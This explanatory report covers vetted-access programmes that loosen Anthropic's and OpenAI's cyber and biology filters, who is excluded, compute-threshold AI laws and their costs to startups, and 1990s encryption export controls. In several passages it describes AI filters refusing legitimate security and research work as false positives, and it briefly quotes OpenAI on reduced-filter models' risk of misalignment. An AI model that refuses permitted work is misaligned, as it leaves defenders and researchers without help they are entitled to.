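A volunteer who maintains an open-source library may want Claude to help her check whether attackers could exploit a reported flaw. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), she needs a paid account to apply. She applies online as an individual, shows a passport or another government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes her security work. Anthropic aims to reply within two days. If it approves her, it loosens its cyber filters for her account but leaves its biology filters unchanged.

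An organisation also has to supply its legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that it protects its accounts to a set standard. Its administrator then assigns access to particular staff. Anthropic keeps the data of everyone enrolled to look for misuse, except for some organisations that have negotiated an exemption. It blocks certain requests at every level, including requests for help with extortion or with attacks that knock a service offline. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

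OpenAI asks more of individuals who apply to Daybreak, its cyber programme formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber. Applicants must be at least 18, pay for a plan, and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. They must also turn on a protected mode that disables passwords and ordinary account recovery. Only then can they start the identity check, and passing it does not guarantee approval. Approved users still have to switch Daybreak on, because the standard filters apply by default.

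These rules have a good reason, since a stolen login to a less restricted model would be valuable to an attacker, but they also give honest users more ways to lose access. An individual who turns off the protected mode can lose approval, and OpenAI warns that someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose their account.

Approved users still get refusals. Fintable (2026) published an email in which Anthropic's safeguards team tells these users to check their settings and then report suspected false positives through a form, so that staff can review the specific block. This process helps later users more than an analyst who is blocked during an incident.

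### The programmes compared

| Programme | Who qualifies | Who decides | What it unlocks | Numbers and waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Project Glasswing, from April 2026 | A small group of organisations that secure critical software | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | Members move into Specialized Access without a new review |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Anthropic | Incident response, malware analysis, validation of vulnerabilities | No default cap on users; target of two days |
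| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations whose staff attack systems with permission, to test them | Anthropic | Penetration testing (those authorised attacks) and exploit development | Up to 75 users; target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | Anthropic, with the US government | Research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 users; no target |
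| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Anthropic, in partnership with the US government | Mythos models with filters designed for professional research | US organisations only in September 2026 |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults on a paid plan, organisations, governments | OpenAI | Fewer refusals on models up to GPT-6 Sol | No published target |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | OpenAI | Fewer refusals on newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, and specialised cyber models | No published target |
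| OpenAI: life-science special access | Select institutions with a service agreement | OpenAI | More detailed answers on dual-use biology | No published target |

Few figures are available on the size of these programmes. In April 2026 OpenAI was expanding its cyber programme from a limited pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. Anthropic's programme pages do not give the number of people enrolled. In October Anthropic aimed to answer every cyber application within seven business days. By December it had cut the target to two days for Defense Access, but reviews for Red Team Access were taking more than two weeks because of high demand.

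The two companies also offer individuals very different access. Anthropic's Defense Access includes Claude Mythos 5.2, from its most capable line of models, so the volunteer in the example could be using it within days. OpenAI lets individuals apply only for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An independent researcher still gets the standard filters on GPT-6 Astra and on the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models.

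OpenAI's caution with Astra is understandable, because it could not rule out that the model has Critical capability for cyberattack. In November OpenAI said it was working on reduced refusals on Astra for Blue users. By the end of the month it had introduced them, but only for Blue users whose organisation already had approval for Red, which left out independent researchers. OpenAI's most specialised cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval even for organisations in Red. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* had described access to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, as reserved for an "inner circle".

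### Who cannot get in

People who are turned away have little reason to publicise it, unlike approved firms, which tend to announce their approval. Neither company gives the number of applications it rejects on its programme pages, so the share of honest applicants who fail is unknown. The best evidence of exclusion is in the providers' rules and notices.

Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can use Anthropic's Defense Access, but it excludes exploit development and offensive tools, which Anthropic reserves for organisations. An informal open-source project has no business registration number, so its maintainers would have to apply individually and could get only Defense Access. This may not matter for most of them, because Defense Access covers validating vulnerabilities, which is what a maintainer usually needs. It matters more to bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting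 flaws to companies, if a company will pay only for a working exploit.

Small security firms face a different obstacle. To get Red Team Access, a testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A firm with neither needs at least two testers with offensive security certificates, a business registration at least a year old, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A sole practitioner with no accreditation or public credit therefore fails, however skilled. So does a firm that can't confirm background checks, controls on outgoing network traffic and company-controlled devices. A large bank probably has all of these already, but a three-person consultancy would have to buy them.

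Even with the right tier of access, the firm may use Claude only on its own systems until Anthropic approves each service the firm sells. It can apply for its staff to use Claude on a customer's behalf, provided the customer sees only finished work. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers type their own requests, so a startup that sells a security chatbot cannot apply. The programme therefore does not help many downstream developers.

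OpenAI's individual route requires its protected sign-in mode, which is unavailable on accounts that an enterprise manages. A security engineer with such an account has to persuade the employer to apply.

Life scientists have had fewer ways to get access than security staff. OpenAI offers its special access programme to select institutions that have service agreements with it. These institutions request an application through their account representative, and OpenAI then weighs their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. A doctoral student cannot apply alone, so the immunology student who said that the restrictions affect half of their work would need a university that has a contract and is willing to ask. Many of the "eligible researchers" whom the notices refer to the programme may therefore be unable to join it.

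Anthropic makes it easier for students to get discounts than to get vetted. Only principal investigators, who lead laboratories, at academic or non-profit institutions can apply for its discounted team plan for scientists, but they can then add the rest of their laboratory (*Expanding support for scientists*). Any researcher can apply for credits of up to $50,000 per project. These discounts and credits make the public model cheaper to use but don't loosen its filters.

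OpenAI also removed an unstated number of people from Daybreak Blue after it found a technical fault in its verification process. The company apologised and called this its own error, but they had to apply again under the current rules, with no promise of approval. When an applicant fails verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or explain which check went wrong, so an honest applicant whose document scans badly would struggle to fix the problem. Anthropic allows a new application after seven days.

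AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved for access about three hours later. It infers from the early approvals that Anthropic looked for public work tied to a named organisation, such as conference talks or published flaws. This is one case and one observer's guess, both from before Anthropic divided the programme into tiers. If the guess is right, the approval process would disadvantage people early in their careers and those whose employers don't let them publish.

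### The US government's part

In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in stages, beginning with partners whose names it shared with the US government. Other firms had to wait, however good their purpose. The US order against two Claude models that month also exempted some partners, so being on a provider's list mattered for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers. OpenAI now counts GPT-5.6 Sol among its ordinary models, which customers can use with the standard filters.

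The government still helps vet users of some of the least restricted models. It works with Anthropic on every application for Specialized Access, though Glasswing's members move into that tier without a new review for current models. It is also Anthropic's partner in the Life Sciences Verification Program. R&D World reported that in early September Anthropic was admitting only selected US organisations to that programme, by invitation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life-science researchers can now apply.

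Customers abroad are the clearest case of people excluded for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it was available only to some US organisations, although Anthropic promised in *Made with Fable 5.1* to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI says it cannot approve people for whom it is unavailable. Anthropic considers, among other factors, an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. A hospital may therefore be rejected because its country's security services can demand access, even if its staff are trustworthy.

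The same pattern held for governments. The UK's AISI was the only non-American government organisation to get Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Canada, France, India, Japan and several other countries had set up similar institutes. The public lost more from their exclusion than it would have from a private firm's, because security experts widely cited AISI's findings, which came out six days after Mythos was announced, and the other institutes could have checked them.

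Anthropic has a reasonable case for caution, because if a government can force a company to share a model, the person Anthropic vetted no longer controls who uses it. But the rule still depends on where applicants live, which honest applicants can do little to change.

### Is the alternative no release at all?

Anthropic defends Project Glasswing as a head start for defenders. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that it gave Mythos Preview to organisations that secure the world's most important software so that they could find and fix flaws before similarly capable models became generally available or reached malicious actors. The general public had to wait until June for Fable 5, the filtered version. If Anthropic had treated everyone alike, it would have had to withhold the model from everyone until the filters were ready, or release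 it without them.

On this view, an excluded defender loses nothing in absolute terms, because otherwise nobody could use the model. She may even gain, since everyone who installs the update benefits when a vetted team fixes a flaw in a widely used program. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports that in October governments and companies rushed to patch two critical flaws that AI had helped to find, though he names no model or access programme. Fixing a flaw in a company's private systems, however, protects only that company.

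Like the case for Fable 5's broad biology filter, this argument weakens over time, because the alternative to vetted access becomes a more accurate public filter. A provider that has satisfied its most demanding customers through a private programme has less reason to improve the filter for everyone else. So far, Anthropic's record in cybersecurity doesn't support this worry. When it announced Fable 5.1 in September, along with wider access to Mythos, it said the new model's cyber filters would interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often per session than Fable 5's. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities.

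Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different filters, so comparing them shows quite precisely what users outside the vetted programme lose. Anthropic sends some cybersecurity tasks, including penetration testing, writing exploits, and searching compiled programs for flaws without their source code, from Fable 5.1 to its Opus models. Defenders outside the programme can still use Fable 5.1 for other security work. In biology, the filter still covers professional research, so a drug chemist without access loses nearly all of the stronger model's help with her work.

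That help may be worth a lot. Anthropic reports that nearly 50% of the binders designed by Mythos 5.1 worked, across 12 targets, compared with 22% to 35% in its earlier trial with two other models. The two trials used different targets, so the comparison is rough. If nothing else changed, a rise from 35% to 50% would cut the cost of each working binder by about 30% for someone paying a laboratory to test each design.

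OpenAI also acknowledges that models with reduced filters carry extra risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment", but considers wide access for defenders crucial to cyber defence, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. It controls those risks by checking identities, monitoring use and requiring legal promises. These measures don't stop a trusted employee who turns malicious, though a user whose identity has been checked has more to lose than an anonymous one.

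### A head start over competitors

Early access may also help some firms win business from others, and security vendors already advertise it. MIND, which sells software that stops confidential data from leaking, presented its place in the Cyber Verification Program as a first for its part of the industry, according to TechIntelPro's *MIND joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program as first DLP firm*. ArmorCode has also publicised its verified access, and its chief product officer, Mark Lambert, told SecurityBrief US that "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". This marketing shows that firms expect customers to care who has been given access, though not that either product improved.

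The rules could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Glasswing's members enter Anthropic's highest tier automatically for current models, while newcomers go through an in-depth review with no target date. OpenAI's partner programme lets approved companies sell clients products built on its less restricted models, but competitors outside the programme have to build on the filtered version. Large firms are also more likely to meet the security requirements already, so they can apply sooner.

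An organisation's size alone doesn't secure access, at least formally. OpenAI says that a contract or purchase cannot guarantee access to Daybreak, and Anthropic's Defense Access is open to individuals with a paid plan. The objection is stronger for OpenAI's life-science access, which requires a service agreement, and for the tiers above Defense Access, which require applicants to have an organisation behind them.

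Both companies offer financial help to some people who could not otherwise afford access. Anthropic has launched a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. OpenAI invites non-profits, operators of critical infrastructure and open-source maintainers to ask for subsidised use of Daybreak, but its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that expressing interest does not guarantee funding or model access. Funding solves only part of the problem for volunteers who don't belong to an organisation.

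### A public route in Britain

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which could give some scientists access without each having to persuade a company. The lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense, a programme for trusted developers of defences against biological threats. Anthropic has committed up to £100 million in credits, as well as trusted access and technical support. Google DeepMind has made a weaker promise, that it "will look to" provide access to its models.

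The lab will first work on detecting biological threats early and developing vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. It plans to work with universities, companies and three government bodies: the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A virologist at a British university might then use a less restricted model through a joint project, even if her university has no agreement with OpenAI.

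It is unclear how far this widens access, because the government has not set out how a researcher would join a project, who would choose between applicants, or whether a small firm could apply. The first aims leave out most drug research, so a chemist working on heart disease would gain little. The companies also supply the models, and the government's announcement does not say whether the lab could let a scientist use one that a company had refused her.

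## What do rules tied to risk thresholds cost startups and academic labs?

The European Union and three American states have given organisations that build or modify AI models duties such as documenting the model, publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents. Critics say that a large company can handle these duties but a startup or university laboratory can't.

### A cost that doesn't shrink with the firm

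Much of the work of complying with these rules is the same whatever the size of the developer. Someone has to read the law, decide whether it applies, write the documents and keep records. Suppose this work costs $400,000 a year and each employee costs $200,000 a year, both invented figures. The rules then add 10% to the wage bill of a firm of 20 people, as much as hiring two more engineers, but only 0.04% to that of a firm of 5,000.

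A large firm would probably spend more in total, because it has more models to document. The cost per employee is

*F* / *n* + *v*

where *F* is the fixed cost, *n* the number of employees and *v* the part of the cost that grows with each employee. With *v* at $500, the small firm pays $20,500 per employee and the large one $580, which is still a gap of about 35 times.

The rules can still be justified despite these costs, since a model built by 20 people could be as dangerous as one built by 5,000. But the costs make it important to know which small organisations the laws cover.

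### Who the laws cover

The laws measure a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The last column of the table gives my rough estimate of the cost of renting the chips for one training run at each limit.

The cost estimate assumes a chip that performs 10^15 useful operations per second and rents for $3 an hour. It excludes staff and failed experiments.

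| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | In force | One run at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Models above 10^23 operations that generate language, or images or video from text | Technical documents, a summary of the training data, a copyright policy | August 2025 | $83,000 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Models presumed to pose such a risk, above 10^25 operations | The above, plus notifying the Commission and assessing and reducing the risks | August 2025 | $8.3 million |
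| California: SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Release reports, incident reports within 15 days; large firms also publish a safety framework | January 2026 | $83 million |
| New York: RAISE Act | Same limits as California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours; large firms also register and share the regulator's costs | January 2027 | $83 million |
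| Illinois: SB 315 | Same limits as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large firms | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | $83 million |

The European dates and limits come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and the Commission's summary of them. A model above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can contest this. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class.

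Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard. Under these laws, anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report when releasing it, with details such as its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. They must also report critical safety incidents, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue have to write and follow a safety framework. The fines for breaking these rules apply only to those large developers, according to the text of SB 53 in the AI law database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

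California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the limits largely achieve this. A startup or university laboratory that can't pay about $83 million for one training run has no duties as a developer under any of the three laws. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state. California and Illinois have no matching exemption, but this hardly matters while a laboratory would have to spend that much to be covered.

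SB 53 might even help academics, because it sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give more researchers access. The plan takes effect only if the state funds it.

The European limits are much lower and don't depend on revenue. A startup with a few tens of millions of dollars in investment could train a model above 10^25 operations and take on the full systemic-risk duties. Even an academic laboratory could be covered at the lower limit of 10^23 operations. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the models in the guidelines' worked examples have only 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. Those models needed between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. By the time of the guidelines, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that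 might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The Act softens this by exempting models built solely for scientific research and relaxing some duties for openly released ones. The duties at 10^23 operations concern documentation and copyright and have little to do with danger, so complying with them is a cost of regulation but not of over-designation.

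### What computing power and revenue miss

The state laws use computing power as a rough sign of danger and revenue as a sign of ability to pay. Neither measures what a model can do, so the laws could cover a very large model that is no use to a weapon-maker but not a small one trained on virology data until it gave dangerous help.

SB 53's findings acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need new legislation. The first version of New York's law tried to close part of this gap in coverage by including models made by distillation, where a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The amended text has no such rule.

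New York also changed its definition of a large developer. The first version counted any company that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this with the $500 million revenue limit and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A startup with billions in investment and almost no sales would have been a large developer under the first version, but now has only the basic duties. This saves the startup some money, though its model may be as dangerous as a rival's.

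Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the first version of the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The technology industry also pressed for changes, Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

A good argument for using computing power anyway is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an outsider can check the figure. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether they are simple, verifiable and possible to apply in advance. A definition based on capability would meet none of these criteria. If the law covered models according to what they could do, every startup might have to pay another fixed cost, for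 dangerous-capability tests, just to find out whether it was covered.

A false positive under the state laws also does less harm than one in a developer's filter, because the laws don't require a covered company to block requests or hold a model back. A large developer has to describe how it sets its own capability thresholds and what it does when a model crosses them. The computing limit therefore determines which companies must write a plan, but whether users lose access depends on each company's own tests. A company whose model is large but harmless pays for paperwork, and that cost falls mainly on firms with more than $500 million in revenue.

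The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore disregard help that a textbook already gives, but not help that a free open-weight model gives, even if its own model adds nothing.

### Modifying somebody else's model

Most startups adapt a model that a larger company trained. If each adaptation made them the legal provider of a new model, the laws would affect thousands of small firms. The European Commission tried to prevent this by treating a firm that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited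 GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025).

If a company trained the original model with 5 × 10^25 operations, a startup would have to use about 1.7 × 10^25 to cross the threshold, which would cost around $14 million at the prices assumed above. A typical small fine-tuning job might use 10^22 operations and cost about $8,000.

The one-third test is stricter when the original model's training compute is secret, as it often is. A startup that can't be expected to know or estimate that figure uses a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. In the example, the threshold falls from $14 million of computing to $2.8 million. For an ordinary general-purpose model it falls to about $28,000, which a small firm could easily spend. *European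 Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to meet the test. That is plausible when the original figure is known, but the substitute thresholds could cover more firms.

A firm that crosses the threshold by modifying an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the model carries systemic risk, the firm takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. These duties are a heavy burden for a startup, but anyone who spends millions of dollars on further training for one of the most capable models may well have changed what the model can do.

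The state laws have no one-third test. They count operations from both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a startup that adapts another company's model trained with more than 10^26 operations might wonder whether it inherits the total. The California and New York definitions refer to computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", so a firm that does a little fine-tuning on somebody else's model is probably not covered. Illinois omits those words, which leaves more room for doubt. Even if the startup did inherit the total, it would have only the basic duties and would not face the fines, though it might still pay a lawyer to confirm this.

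National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to record their computing assumptions, revenue and links to New York in a memorandum. It adds that buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself make a business a developer under the Act.

### The bill that California's governor vetoed

The fear that laws tied to risk thresholds would hurt small developers was strongest in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

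Almost no startup or university trained models expensive enough for the bill to cover, as its supporters repeatedly pointed out. Critics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, were more worried about the models that startups and academics build on. If companies were held responsible for other people's modified versions of their open-weight models, they might stop publishing the models, and small developers would lose tools they depend on.

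Wiener amended the bill in response. He limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and made anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning responsible for the result. He also dropped a planned state agency and criminal penalties for false statements, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. These changes addressed the complaint about expensive modifications but did less for the cheap ones that startups and academics usually make, since the original developer would still have had some responsibility for those.

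Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This reasoning conflicted with the startups' complaint, since a law that also covered small models would have applied to many more small firms.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, moved from direct mandates towards transparency and reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as much narrower than SB 1047. Because SB 1047 never took effect, nobody can tell whether it would have stopped companies from publishing their models.

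### The figures in the debate

In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that a federal law overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate is much larger than the costs discussed here, but it depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity and doesn't measure what any firm pays to comply. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025.

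CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, has also argued that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most and could lead some services to leave certain states, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Fixed costs support his argument, since a small firm has to understand each state's rules just as a large one does. But his examples were about age verification and differing definitions of AI products, so they don't show that SB 53 or the RAISE Act burdens small firms, which those laws mostly don't cover.

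The laws on frontier models are also too new to have produced much evidence. The New York and Illinois duties begin in January 2027, and California's are less than a year old. The EU's 2021 cost estimates accompanied a first draft that had no rules for general-purpose models, so they don't cover the cost of those rules. The most useful figure would be what a startup spends to comply with the EU's systemic-risk rules, because a small developer is most likely to face heavy duties under those rules.

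Because the state laws overlap, complying with all three probably costs large developers less than one would expect from the number of laws. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour limit also meets California's 15-day limit. Each law accepts federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own if they are at least as strict, though Illinois also requires equivalent audits. But developers still have to file separately and, in Illinois, pay an auditor each year.

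The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would create a single standard by stopping states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. The bill's co-sponsor Lori Trahan proposed in November that stricter state laws should survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The bill covers only developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations, so it would change little for a typical startup whether or not stricter state laws survive.

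### Duties that arrive by contract

A small firm below every threshold can still take on duties through the licence of the model it uses. In the EU, the company that trained a model normally remains responsible for it when somebody else builds it into a product, but PPC Land notes an exception for developers that explicitly exclude distribution there. If a startup sells a product in the EU built on a model with that exclusion, the startup can become the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. A licence clause could therefore require a 20-person company to document a model that it did not train and whose training data it has never seen. The startup can avoid this by choosing another model, if a good enough one is available.

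The state laws could also shift costs indirectly. A developer with 72 hours to report an incident has a reason to require its customers to tell it about problems quickly. New York's law also allows a large developer to argue in its defence that someone else was responsible for the harm. A firm that builds on the developer's model may therefore want insurance or legal advice, even though the law gives it no duties. These are possible consequences of the laws' text, and a firm that sells an ordinary writing assistant would have little reason to worry about them.

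Small developers could lose more when companies withhold models. In 2024 Meta excluded companies based in the EU from its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images, which startups elsewhere could download and adapt. The case shows that regulation can lead a company to withhold a model, but not that computing thresholds do, because Meta had complained mainly about uncertainty over European privacy law. PPC Land reports that Meta also declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

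Withholding a model is over-designation only if the model was safe to publish. The laws make that mistake more likely if their duties are much heavier for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The state laws' reporting duties are no heavier for open-weight models, but a developer that must assess and reduce systemic risks under the EU Act has fewer ways to do so once anyone can download the model.

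## What did the cryptography export controls of the 1990s cost?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks, hospitals and online shoppers depend on it, but terrorists and foreign armies also use it to hide their plans from US intelligence. For most of the 1990s the US government therefore classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, a precedent for the legal order it issued against two Claude models in June 2026. Economists, judges and security researchers have since examined the damage the export controls did, but their benefits are still mostly secret.

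### Why each extra bit doubles the work

A key is a string of bits, each a one or a zero. Every additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2^*n* possible keys of *n* bits. An eavesdropper who finds no flaw in the encryption can still try keys one by one until the message makes sense, a method known as brute force. On average, she will have to try about half of them.

| Key length | Possible keys | Work compared with 40 bits |
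|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 65,536 times as much |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.1 × 10^26 times as much |

American firms could generally export products with 40-bit keys. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in the 1970s and which protected much of the world's banking, used 56-bit keys.

According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a single workstation had broken a 40-bit key in about a week. The same machine would have needed more than 1,250 years to break a 56-bit key.

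Two public demonstrations on ordinary research computers made it hard to dispute that 40-bit keys were weak. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key, in eight days with about 120 workstations and two larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit challenge set by the company RSA Data Security in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations.

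Each broken 40-bit key exposed only one message, so an eavesdropper had to repeat the work for every message. The National Research Council thought wide use of 40-bit encryption would still have improved security considerably, because so much data travelled unprotected. But 40-bit encryption gave little protection to a company with one valuable secret and a determined rival.

Encryption held to a fixed key length also gets weaker every year. The National Research Council assumed that computers double in speed every 18 months for the same money, and each doubling cancels out one bit of key length. It complained that the government had made no significant change to the rules since 1992. On its assumption, an export-grade product became about six times easier to break between then and 1996.

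The committee underestimated how fast this would happen. It expected DES to be good enough for most commercial purposes for another decade, because only the best-funded organisations could try every 56-bit key. Two years later a group of enthusiasts built a machine called Deep Crack for $250,000 that did it in days. Its custom chips tested keys far more cheaply than general-purpose computers. The committee had at least recommended that the government raise the limit periodically.

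### The choices open to a software firm

The State Department ran the controls until the end of 1996. The House Judiciary Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1999), a report on a bill to relax the controls, explains that the department generally allowed exports of products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. Firms needed a special licence for anything stronger. The government was more lenient with products used only for banking transactions, or for checking a user's identity without hiding any data. It did not limit what firms could sell inside the United States.

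An American firm that wanted to add 128-bit encryption to its email program could make a strong version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everybody else. It would have to develop, test and support both, and keep the strong one from leaving the country. The foreign version would also be harder to sell. The National Research Council observed that when buyers compared two otherwise identical products, they treated the stronger one's security as normal and the weaker one's as inferior.

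The domestic and export versions of a product would also have to work together. An American customer who wrote to a supplier in Paris could use only the encryption the supplier had. American companies with foreign branches and partners had this problem constantly, because a spy could attack the same document at its foreign end.

The firm could avoid this expense by selling one weak version everywhere. The National Research Council found that many vendors, especially of software, weakened their domestic products for this reason. American customers thus lost protection because of a rule that did not apply to them, though the government probably considered them the least suspicious users.

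Otherwise the firm could apply for a licence or give up its foreign sales. Licence decisions sometimes took many months or even years, while a customer might negotiate and complete a purchase in days or weeks. A firm that waited could lose the order even if the government eventually granted the licence.

From the end of 1996, the government also let firms export 56-bit products if they promised to build key recovery into future ones, so that a trusted third party could recover a customer's key for the police. The government would renew the permission every six months if the firm met agreed milestones, and planned to end the arrangement after two years. The House Judiciary Committee records critics' objection that current 56-bit products were either safe to export or not, whatever a company promised about its next product. That objection is sound if the controls existed only to prevent the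 export of dangerous products, but the government also wanted to shape the next generation of products, and a firm's promise was relevant to that. As a result, the government could restrict a firm's product because the firm had declined to cooperate, rather than because the product was dangerous.

### Sixty billion dollars

The first widely quoted estimate of the cost came from the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies that included IBM and AT&T. The group expected American firms to lose up to 30% of $200 billion in computer system sales in 2000, according to *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996), a brief in the San Francisco Examiner. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, published a second estimate in April 1998. Its lead author, Erik Olbeter, called it the first systematic calculation by an organisation outside the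 industry, according to *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998).

| Estimate | Total loss | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Up to $60 billion | 2000 | Up to $60 billion |
| Economic Strategy Institute, low | $35 billion | Five years | $7 billion |
| Economic Strategy Institute, high | $96 billion | Five years | $19 billion |
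| Economic Strategy Institute, high, with key escrow | $140 billion | Five years | $28 billion |

McCullagh's *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (1998) gives the institute's two higher figures. The $140 billion includes the cost of building a key escrow system, in which somebody other than the user keeps a copy of each key.

The industry's figure is between three and nine times the institute's yearly average for the controls alone, mainly because it assumes that foreign buyers would reject entire computer systems over their encryption. In *A little skepticism over $60 billion* (1996), a discussion on the Cypherpunks mailing list, a poster called tallpaul doubted that purchasing agents would give up IBM mainframes, Dell computers and Windows just because no secure encryption program would run on them. A buyer could keep the American computer and install foreign encryption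 software. Tallpaul also wanted to abolish the export laws, so he had no motive to play down their cost.

The National Research Council found the same year that foreign customers were knowingly buying American products with weak encryption because the other features were better, which also counts against the 30% figure. The Council's committee expected this advantage to shrink as more customers came to need high security. By 1998, encryption had become a "checklist item" for business buyers of many kinds of software, and its absence was a "deal breaker", according to the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Encryption, a panel advising the Commerce Department. The 30% figure was an upper limit in any case, and it looks more plausible for software than for whole computers.

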